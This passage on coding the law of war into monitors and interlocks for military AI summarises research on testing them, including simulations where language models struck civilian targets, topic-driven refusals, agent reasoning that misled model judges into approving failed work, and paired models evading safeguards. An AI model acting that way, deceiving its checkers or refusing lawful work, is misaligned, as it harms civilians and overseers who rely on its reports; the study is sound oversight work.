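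The formula for minimising harm can also select the more harmful of two attacks. An attack with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2, while one with a harm of 20 and an advantage of 110 has a ratio of about 0.18. The formula selects the second, which harms ten times as many people. Kwik and colleagues include military advantage in this test because the law doesn't expect commanders to give up too much of it to spare civilians. That is a fair reading of the duty to do what is feasible, but a bare ratio allows any amount of extra harm if the advantage increases enough.

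To get the numbers, they suggest having people score many possible outcomes of attacks for military advantage, civilian lives and other values, then training a machine-learning model to predict those scores. The design keeps this model separate from the legal tests, which run as explicit rules. An auditor could then see that an attack passed because 0.2 is less than 0.25, but could not easily see why the model gave the radar a 10, and most of a dispute about proportionality would be about that score.

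Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers usually call these assessments qualitative and subjective. Their system is hypothetical, and they make no claim about whether its parts could be built. They aim to show that the legal tests can be programmed, and they succeed for the comparisons themselves. They also point out that a weapon can skip the tests for proportionality and minimising harm if it works only where no civilian harm is expected. This is the most useful result for a drafter, because it replaces a judgement that is hard to formalise with a boundary on a chart. Someone still has to establish that the area inside the boundary is free of civilians and will stay that way.

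### A monitor that checks place, time and text

Arkin's governor mostly checks the situation at one moment, but some rules are broken only by a series of steps that each look harmless. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for such cases. The monitor supervises software that helps military staff, for example by arranging medical evacuations. A language model proposes actions such as designating a landing zone or sharing a casualty's record, and the monitor determines whether they may go ahead. None of the paper's scenarios involved firing a weapon.

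In their main example, the assistant requests the protective medical marking for a flight and gets it. It plans a route across the front line, which a medical flight may take. It then amends the cargo list, where the load type still reads "cargo" but the notes mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across the line. A medical aircraft carrying ammunition may not use the marking, but a monitor can detect the violation only by combining three facts: the marking is still in force, the notes mention ammunition, and the aircraft is leaving friendly territory.

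The monitor therefore runs three separate checks on the same record of events.

The location check uses a map on which landing zones and computer networks are both points joined by lines, so it can follow where an aircraft may go and where a patient's record may travel. It tests whether a threat can reach a point, which depends on more than distance. If the required distance is four kilometres, the check rejects a landing zone three kilometres from a threat across open ground, but accepts one two and a half kilometres away because the terrain between them gives cover.

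The time check uses the record of earlier events. A launch needs a recent enough clearance, and an urgent casualty has to leave within the hour. As with the harbour gun, a permission covers only the case it names, so authority to share one casualty's record does not cover another's.

The text check reads markings and free-text notes. Because a word match in a note is weaker evidence than an official marking, the monitor uses four verdicts instead of two: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The worst verdict from any check decides the outcome. The operator can set the monitor to refuse presumed violations or refer them to a person.

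#### Trying each action on a copy

Before allowing an action, the monitor applies it to a copy of its model of the world, checks the result, and undoes the change. It lets the real action go ahead only if the result passed, so a refused action leaves nothing to repair.

Testing an action in simulation first works well for moving a file or booking a flight, because the software can predict the effect almost perfectly. A weapon's monitor would have to predict where fragments will land and who will be there, and the trial would be only as reliable as that prediction.

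#### Results with and without the monitor

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine scenarios that end in a violation and nine legitimate ones for each of two military settings, medical evacuation and supply convoys. The results in the two settings were identical, largely because the team designed the convoy scenarios as copies of the medical ones.

| Checks in use | Violations that got through | Legitimate scenarios refused |
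|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one of the three | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair (place and text) | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, with doubtful cases sent to a person | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, with doubtful cases refused | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A simpler monitor that judges each action alone | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The single violation in the fourth row was a doubtful case that the monitor referred to a person instead of refusing. The last row is the best evidence for giving the monitor a memory. A check that ignores earlier steps cannot tell whether someone has already given permission, so it blocks some people who have permission and misses some violations.

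Even with no failures in nine scenarios, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, so the team generated 400 randomised scenarios per setting. In these, the full monitor missed no violations and refused nothing legitimate. However, the scenarios were variations on seven kinds that the team had invented, so they show little about how the monitor would handle other kinds.

The randomised scenarios exposed a mistake in the program. One part looked up a permission under the name of the partner organisation and another under the type of network, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of a certain kind. The handwritten scenarios had missed this because none granted permission before making that kind of request. Drafters who turn rules into constraints should expect such errors, which come from the translation rather than the rule.

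To measure how much the monitor hinders evacuations, the team ran 400 simulations with a simple planner that did not know the rules on sharing records. Without the monitor, 77% of the runs broke a rule, and the casualty's record always arrived. With it, no run broke a rule, and the record arrived in 85%. The planner often recovered from a refusal by choosing another hospital or asking for the missing authority, which usually took two extra actions. It gave up in 60 runs because no permitted hospital was within reach. In a harbour under attack, similar failures would be missed defences. A much smaller trial with a language model as the planner also had no violations under the monitor.

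Each check took about five millionths of a second, not counting a language model's processing time. An established program for checking rules about time gave the same results as the team's own time check at every point. No outside program has confirmed the checks of place and text, and the text check is only a fixed list of words, a placeholder for a better method.

The monitor's guarantee fails if actions can bypass it or if the evidence it relies on is false.

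Kekatos and colleagues treat a missing fact as false. Their monitor looks for violations, and a record that does not exist yet cannot be in the wrong place. This is sensible for computer files, but a drafter who applied the same rule to a weapon would face the friendly boat problem, because a missing position on a battlefield usually means that nobody knows where something is.

### Rules and intent as executable legal clauses

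In these designs, programmers translate an order into code, and the order remains a separate document. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two. When an officer approved a mission plan under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the plan would take effect both as a legal document and as rules that the machine executes. The proposal covers rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent, as well as business contracts between companies' AI systems.

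An operator would first register each system to a responsible legal person, such as a defence ministry. The planner would write the order in its usual format and attach an exact rule to the paragraphs that allow one, stating the condition, the action it permits or forbids, and who must be told. Software that the proposal calls a "legal interlock" would then check each action and allow it, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central system that has information the machine lacks. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require separate approvals from several officers' interlocks.

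The proposal illustrates this with a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains where it will probably lose its radio link. An onboard chip holds four of the plan's clauses and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, with or without the link. When contact returns, the drone sends a record of its decisions and receives any cancellation of its orders. If contact does not return, its authority ends at the limits in the plan. This arrangement resembles Devitt's advance control directive, with a chip added to enforce it.

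Intent is the hardest part to turn into a constraint that a machine can check. Blycha and colleagues accept that exact rules suit thresholds, boundaries and expiry dates, but not the question of whether a system acted within the spirit of its mandate. A clause about intent stays in ordinary language, and an evaluator named in advance judges whether the system complied. The evaluator may be a person, an AI model or a combination. Machine-learning components may deny an action or send it to a person, but may never turn a denial into permission, which is another form of the asymmetric rule proposed earlier.

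When a clause has both wording and code, the code normally decides what the machine may do at the time, and the wording normally prevails in any later dispute. In the proposal's civilian example, an agent has to call home for instructions, then buys tickets only as instructed and passes the coded rule. A person or a court decides afterwards whether it behaved as a good agent should, unless the parties have also asked the evaluator to judge each purchase. A drone could likewise satisfy every coded clause of its orders and still violate their wording, and the record would help investigators establish this only after the strike.

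Nobody appears to have built the system for a weapon. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations comparing AI agents with and without the architecture are running on a supercomputer, but have published no results. They have yet to write a formal specification or analyse how the system could be attacked, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They state that judgements of distinction and proportionality stay with the commander and the legal officer. Companies connected with the authors have applied for patents on the architecture, which gives them a commercial interest in its adoption.

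#### Could software encode the Geneva Conventions?

Programmers have encoded other laws. Blycha and colleagues cite a 1986 project that expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program, and Catala, a programming language that the French public finance administration has used for parts of its tax law. Most such work is still at the pilot stage and deals with prescriptive rules, such as those on tax and eligibility for benefits.

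Arkin's governor was also meant to hold the law of war in coded form in its long-term memory. One prohibition in the demonstration repeats Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids attacks on civilian hospitals. Software can apply that article easily if it has an accurate list of hospitals. But under Article 19, a hospital loses its protection if it is used, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning has gone unheeded. Deciding whether that has happened requires judging what people are doing inside the building. A program with only Article 18 would be stricter than the law, which is acceptable in a monitor that can only block attacks.

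So software can encode parts of the Conventions and stricter substitutes for some of the rest, but this falls far short of being able to decide whether any given attack complies with the Conventions.

### The objection from undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This appears to rule out a general test of whether a weapon will obey the law.

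No tool can determine, for every weapon's software, whether it would ever fire at a hospital. Any ordinary program can be built into weapon software that runs the program first and then fires at a hospital if and only if the program stops. A tool that could determine whether this weapon would ever fire at a hospital could therefore also determine whether the program ever stops, and no tool can do that for every program.

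The proof is sound, but a runtime monitor doesn't need such a tool. When the weapon's software proposes to fire, the monitor compares that one proposal with the rules. For the harbour gun this takes four tests on recorded facts, and each test is certain to finish. Kekatos and colleagues use rules of this kind only, which refer to past events and the present state of the world but not to the future. Engineers can also restrict the weapon's software to simple designs that a tool can analyse completely.

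The objection is stronger against rules that require something to happen. Kekatos and colleagues note that their monitor cannot express a duty such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility, because the casualty could still arrive later. A drafter can add a deadline, such as 14:00, but the monitor can then detect a breach only at the deadline, when it is too late to prevent it. Monitors are therefore much better at stopping a forbidden shot than at ensuring that a required defence takes place.

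Some rules are also hard to express in logic. One such rule is that a record must have no route to a forbidden computer. No single formula in the logic that Kekatos and colleagues use for time can express this rule for every network, because a route may pass through any number of links. Someone could list every route in a known network, but the list would go out of date as soon as anyone opened a new connection. The team therefore checks rules about place with a separate program that searches for routes.

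Simple conditions make it easier for a drafter to check rules for conflicts. If a set of rules depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are just over a million combinations, and a computer can check them all in moments for cases where one rule requires what another forbids. This would expose a conflict like the one between the two rules about guarding the checkpoint's gates. Many richer logics can also express conditions about "every boat" or "some route", but in these logics no method can determine for every set of rules whether it contains a contradiction, because the search may never end if there is none.

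### The objection from open-ended legal terms

Legislators chose words such as "reasonable", "feasible" and "excessive" because they could not foresee every case, and as Hart argued, any definition leaves some cases in doubt. If a programmer defines a reasonable warning as two radio calls, the program will accept two calls made on a frequency that the crew cannot hear. On this view, translating the law into code inevitably changes it.

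Blycha and colleagues answer that the code does not have to restate the legal term. The order keeps the word "reasonable", with whatever meaning a court would give it, and the code adds a specific requirement, such as two calls on the civil distress frequency. A weapon that makes the calls has met the coded requirement, but its warning may still have been unreasonable.

The reply works if everyone distinguishes the monitor's approval from a legal opinion. People under pressure may treat one as the other, as Smith feared soldiers would. The interlock's records could encourage this, because a file full of "allow" verdicts looks like proof of lawful conduct. The screen and the record should therefore show which tests an action passed and which questions nobody has assessed, such as "Area, time and permission checked; proportionality not assessed", instead of just a green light.

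The coded requirement also has to be strict enough to be useful. If a drafter replaces "take all feasible precautions" with "stay 200 metres from any listed hospital", the law may require far more of the weapon than the code does. Raising the distance to two kilometres to be safe may prevent the weapon from hitting a rocket launcher that is shelling the hospital.

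## Testing whether a system keeps to its rules

To find out whether a limit of 200 metres from a hospital is too short, or two kilometres too long, a reviewer has to test the weapon in encounters where it should hold fire and in encounters where it should shoot. The test has to cover the sensors, software, monitor and crew together, because a monitor can't correct a false label.

### What to measure

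A single overall score can make a useless weapon look reliable. Suppose a reviewer stages 1,000 encounters, ten of which are attacks. A weapon that never fires gets 99% of them right but stops no attack. The reviewer should report wrongful fire as a share of the harmless encounters and missed defence as a share of the attacks, and count a defence that comes too late as missed.

Reviewers should count a system's requests for help separately. A weapon that refers every contact to an officer may never fire wrongly, but if 40 contacts appear in an hour, the officer has to answer one every 90 seconds on average. Reviewers should record how often the system requested help, whether anyone could have answered in time, and how often it went ahead when it should have requested help.

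A refusal is different from a useful request for help, which tells the officer which fact is missing. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and counted any refusal as a failure. Two of the models refused some questions about weapons control status, apparently because words such as "engage" set off filters against violent content. Refusals of this sort give the officer no useful information.

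The reviewer should also test what the system does when identification data are missing, late or contradictory, and write down the correct response beforehand. For missing data, the reviewer can remove a friendly aircraft's transponder reply. For late data, he can send a new message containing a position that is twelve minutes old. For contradictory data, he can have the camera identify a vessel as a ferry while the radar identifies it as a missile boat.

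In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models planned military operations when information was missing or contradictory. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario, and in other runs replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They report that performance fell severely as information disappeared. But random deletion may remove the weather in one scenario and the only mention of civilians in another, so a reviewer who wants to know how a system responds to a failure of identification friend or foe (IFF) has to test that failure specifically.

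### Building tests from accidents and from pairs

Past accidents supply combinations of faults that few testers would invent. A test based on the Vincennes could first give the system only what the ship's tapes recorded. In that run, it should hold fire. A second run could add the crew's false reports of a military code and a descent. The system should detect the conflict between the reports and the tape data and request another observation. The test set should also include real attacks, such as the one on the Stark, so that a weapon cannot pass by never firing.

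Language models may have read about famous accidents in training. Li and colleagues based their scenarios on real wars since 1945, removed the names, and discarded any scenario that a model appeared to remember. One of their checks for memorised text needs the model's word probabilities, so they could run it only on models for which these were available. A tester should therefore also change the distances, places and types of aircraft, and keep some tests hidden from the developers.

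Pairs of encounters that differ in one fact show whether the system uses that fact. The examples below draw on rules discussed earlier.

| Same in both | First encounter | Second encounter | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack boat meets every other condition of the harbour gun's rule | The officer gave permission one minute ago | He gave it three minutes ago | May fire, then hold |
| Tanks are on the road within the permitted hours | Nobody is on foot nearby | A family is 100 metres away | May fire, then hold |
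| An aircraft gives no IFF reply and its identity is in doubt | The IFF set is working | The set is faulty | Give the silence a little weight, then none |
| A fishing boat is outside the closed channel | The scenario names the Baltic | It names the Red Sea | Hold both times |

A system that fires in both tank encounters has ignored the family, even if its average score is good. The two fishing boat encounters should instead produce the same result, because a difference would show that an irrelevant fact had affected the decision.

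### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the system fires wrongly in a proportion *p* of harmless encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a wrongful shot is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The last column applies each bound to 20,000 harmless contacts a year, roughly the number in the earlier radar example.

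| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on wrongful fire | Wrongful shots a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

A run of 300 trials without a violation rules out only violation rates of about 1% or more. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. At 20 live trials a day, that would take more than four years, so most of the trials have to be simulations, with live trials to check that the simulator is realistic.

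A single wrongful shot raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. One wrongful shot in 30,000 trials puts the bound at about 1.6 in 10,000, and the reviewer would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The reviewer also has to count failed attempts at the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a wrongful shot, so a developer who keeps repeating the test can expect to pass by luck after about twenty attempts.

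None of these trials measures how often the system fails to defend against an attack. Measuring that requires a separate set of simulated attacks. By the same arithmetic, 300 attacks without a miss show only that the system probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks.

#### Why near-copies do not count

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are ten scenarios run 30 times each. If the software always responds to a scenario in the same way, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

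If the results vary somewhat between repeats, a standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what the trials are worth:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

*m* is the number of repeats of each scenario, and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.2, the 300 trials give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the bound is about 7%. If all the trials are clean, the tester can't estimate *r* from them because the results don't vary, so he has to assume a value and defend it.

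Running 30,000 trials that differ only by one knot in a boat's speed will not help much either. The simulator may leave out whatever causes real failures, such as the unusual radio conditions on the day of the Vincennes shooting. If a system carries memory from one trial to the next, the results are also not independent, so testers should reset the memory before each trial or treat the whole series as one trial.

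### What tests of language models have found

Language models can answer questions about the rules correctly and still take actions that break them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.4% on the questions that Johns and colleagues asked, tying for the best result. Yet in a simulated war it attacked civilian targets in about a third of the runs.

The simulation comes from Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Six fictional countries respond to a surprise air and missile attack by one of them on its neighbour. The same language model makes the decisions for all six. On each of 14 turns, every country chooses up to three of 30 actions, which range from peace talks to air strikes. Drinkall ran the war 30 times with each of three models and used four measures:

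- the number of strikes on civilian targets per run
- the number of strikes per run on dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants
- the average expected civilian deaths from a strike on either kind of target
- the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each run, averaged over the runs

Each type of target has a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall took these numbers from three of the deadliest recorded attacks on each type, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting casualties.

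| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About a third | About a sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini 2.5 differ by a statistically significant amount in civilian strikes, though both averages are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 2.03 to 4.91 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.11 to 1.69 for Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o's average is not clearly different from either. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest expected deaths per strike, at 28.4 compared with 17.6 for Gemini 2.5, but on both measures of expected deaths only its difference from GPT-4o was statistically significant.

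The models struck civilians more often as the war went on. A civilian strike occurred on 2.5% of turns in the first four turns and on 25.3% in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed most of these strikes.

Drinkall also set the same war in three regions, a test like the fishing boat pair above. The region had no clear effect on strikes against civilian targets, but Gemini 2.5 chose 1.82 times as many strikes against dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

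These results are weak evidence about obedience because the instructions contained no rules of engagement. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no people played the same game for comparison. All 90 runs also used the same basic scenario, so they don't show how these models behave in wars generally.

Newer models have since replaced all three. In January and February 2026, Li and colleagues tested some of their successors on 136 scenarios involving problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected sites. They measured how often a model's recommendation complied with the law and, separately, how often it refused to answer.

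| Model | Compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that runs on a laptop | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke the law about one in every twelve times it had the opportunity. Higher refusal rates were not associated with better compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower compliance score. The large commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. The commercial models' refusals seem to have depended partly on the subject, not just on whether the proposed action was lawful.

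The scores come from a panel of three language models that were also among the models tested. The panel applied checklists written by military lawyers, which limits its discretion, but like the judge in the checkpoint simulation, it may overlook the same problems as the planners. The two benchmarks also measure different things, so comparing 92% compliance with 0.90 civilian strikes doesn't show whether models have improved. Both test written plans, not how a weapon responds to a boat or an aircraft.

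### Which claims a test can support

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, software meant to search intelligence systems continuously and offer commanders options. It is agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines how much confidence such testing can justify. It draws on 240 testing practices extracted from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. A case for using a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and the paper finds that the argument is the weak part. By the time a commander relies on the system, it may have new tools, different memories and other agents to work with,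 so the results of even a well-run test may no longer apply.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

| Claim | Evidence | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The system is reliable for one stated role under stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do | An enemy can create conditions nobody described |
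| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Checks of each step, including the order of steps and the tools used | Checking every step is costly, and many tasks have no single right answer |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Runtime monitors and proofs about exact rules | A mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs with the same model, tools and starting memory | A steady average can hide erratic results on particular tasks |

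Using another language model to check the steps saves labour, but the agent's written reasoning can mislead that model. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised model judges' rate of wrongly approving failed work by as much as 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore results, but not to certify a system.

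Claims about groups of agents are harder to support than claims about single agents, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In one experiment, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used both together got harmful output 43% of the time. A tester can look for a similar effect by planting a known error in one agent's message and tracking how it changes. If "possible boat" becomes "hostile boat" after three agents pass it on, the group has become more certain without new evidence.

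Richard and colleagues ran no tests, and many of the methods they discuss are recent and untried in military use. They also left out whether a person can supervise such a system effectively, because that requires experiments with people. Their list of claims is therefore a plan for testing, and no system has yet been shown to satisfy those claims, though classified programmes may have gone further.

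### Testing again after a change

A clean test record applies to the version of the system that was tested. If developers replace the model after 30,000 trials, they can't count those trials towards the new model unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

A compressed copy of a model needs its own testing. Developers often store a model's numbers less precisely so that it will run on a small computer. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, reducing each number from 16 bits to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

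A new sensor makes different mistakes, so recordings from the old sensor can't show how the system will handle them. The tester needs new recordings of friendly, civilian and hostile contacts. Tests of whether the software applies a rule correctly to given facts usually don't need to be repeated.

When only a rule changes, the tester can replay old encounters under the new version and examine every case where the result differs. Suppose the guards at the checkpoint want to lower their speed limit from 30 to 15 kilometres an hour. At 400 cars a day, a month's records contain about 12,000 encounters, enough to show how many more harmless drivers would meet all the conditions for opening fire. But both harmless drivers and bombers may slow down once they know the new limit, so the replay may overcount how many would meet those conditions.

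Some systems change their behavior without any update. An agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships may pass its own guesses from one watch to the next along with the sightings, and act differently as the guesses accumulate. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and regularly giving both versions the same live inputs. A growing difference between their responses would trigger a retest. How large that difference should be is still an open question, so a commander should also set an expiry date for the test results and name someone to renew them.

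After fixing a fault, developers should rerun the test that exposed it and also run new tests they haven't seen, because the fix may work only for the original test.

### What a log must hold

After a wrongful shot, an investigator has to work out whether the rule was bad, the report was false, or the weapon or its crew broke the rule. For that, the log needs:

- the exact wording and code of every rule in force
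- each threat report as it arrived, with its original source, the time of the observation and its route
- the sensor data behind each label, and whether each sensor was working
- the result of every condition: true, false or unknown
- the version of the software and the contents of its memory
- what the crew saw and heard, and when anyone gave, refused or withdrew permission
- what the weapon did, and what the target turned out to be

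It should cover encounters in which nobody fired, or missed defences and near misses will leave no trace.

The investigator can then apply the rule twice, first to the facts the system had at the time and then to the true ones.

| The rule applied to the reported facts | The rule applied to the true facts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids fire | Either result | The weapon or crew broke the rule |
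| Permits fire | Forbids fire | The report was false |
| Permits fire | Permits fire | The rule was bad |

The rule was at fault in the case of the father at the checkpoint, because it permitted the shot even though every condition was true. In the Tornado case, the fault was in the report, since correcting the missile label would have removed the permission to fire. A reviewer could reasonably add that a rule that lets one software label justify a shot also needs changing, but can't determine from the log how much evidence a rule should require.

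If the software includes a language model, a tester can replay the encounter by feeding the system the recorded inputs instead of live ones. The model may respond differently each time, so the tester should run the replay many times and count how often the system fires. The tester can then change one item, such as a remembered guess that the boat was hostile, and repeat the runs to see whether the system fires less often. This works only if the log shows where the item came from, which requires the system to record the source when it first stores the item. Richard and colleagues found that few systems do this.
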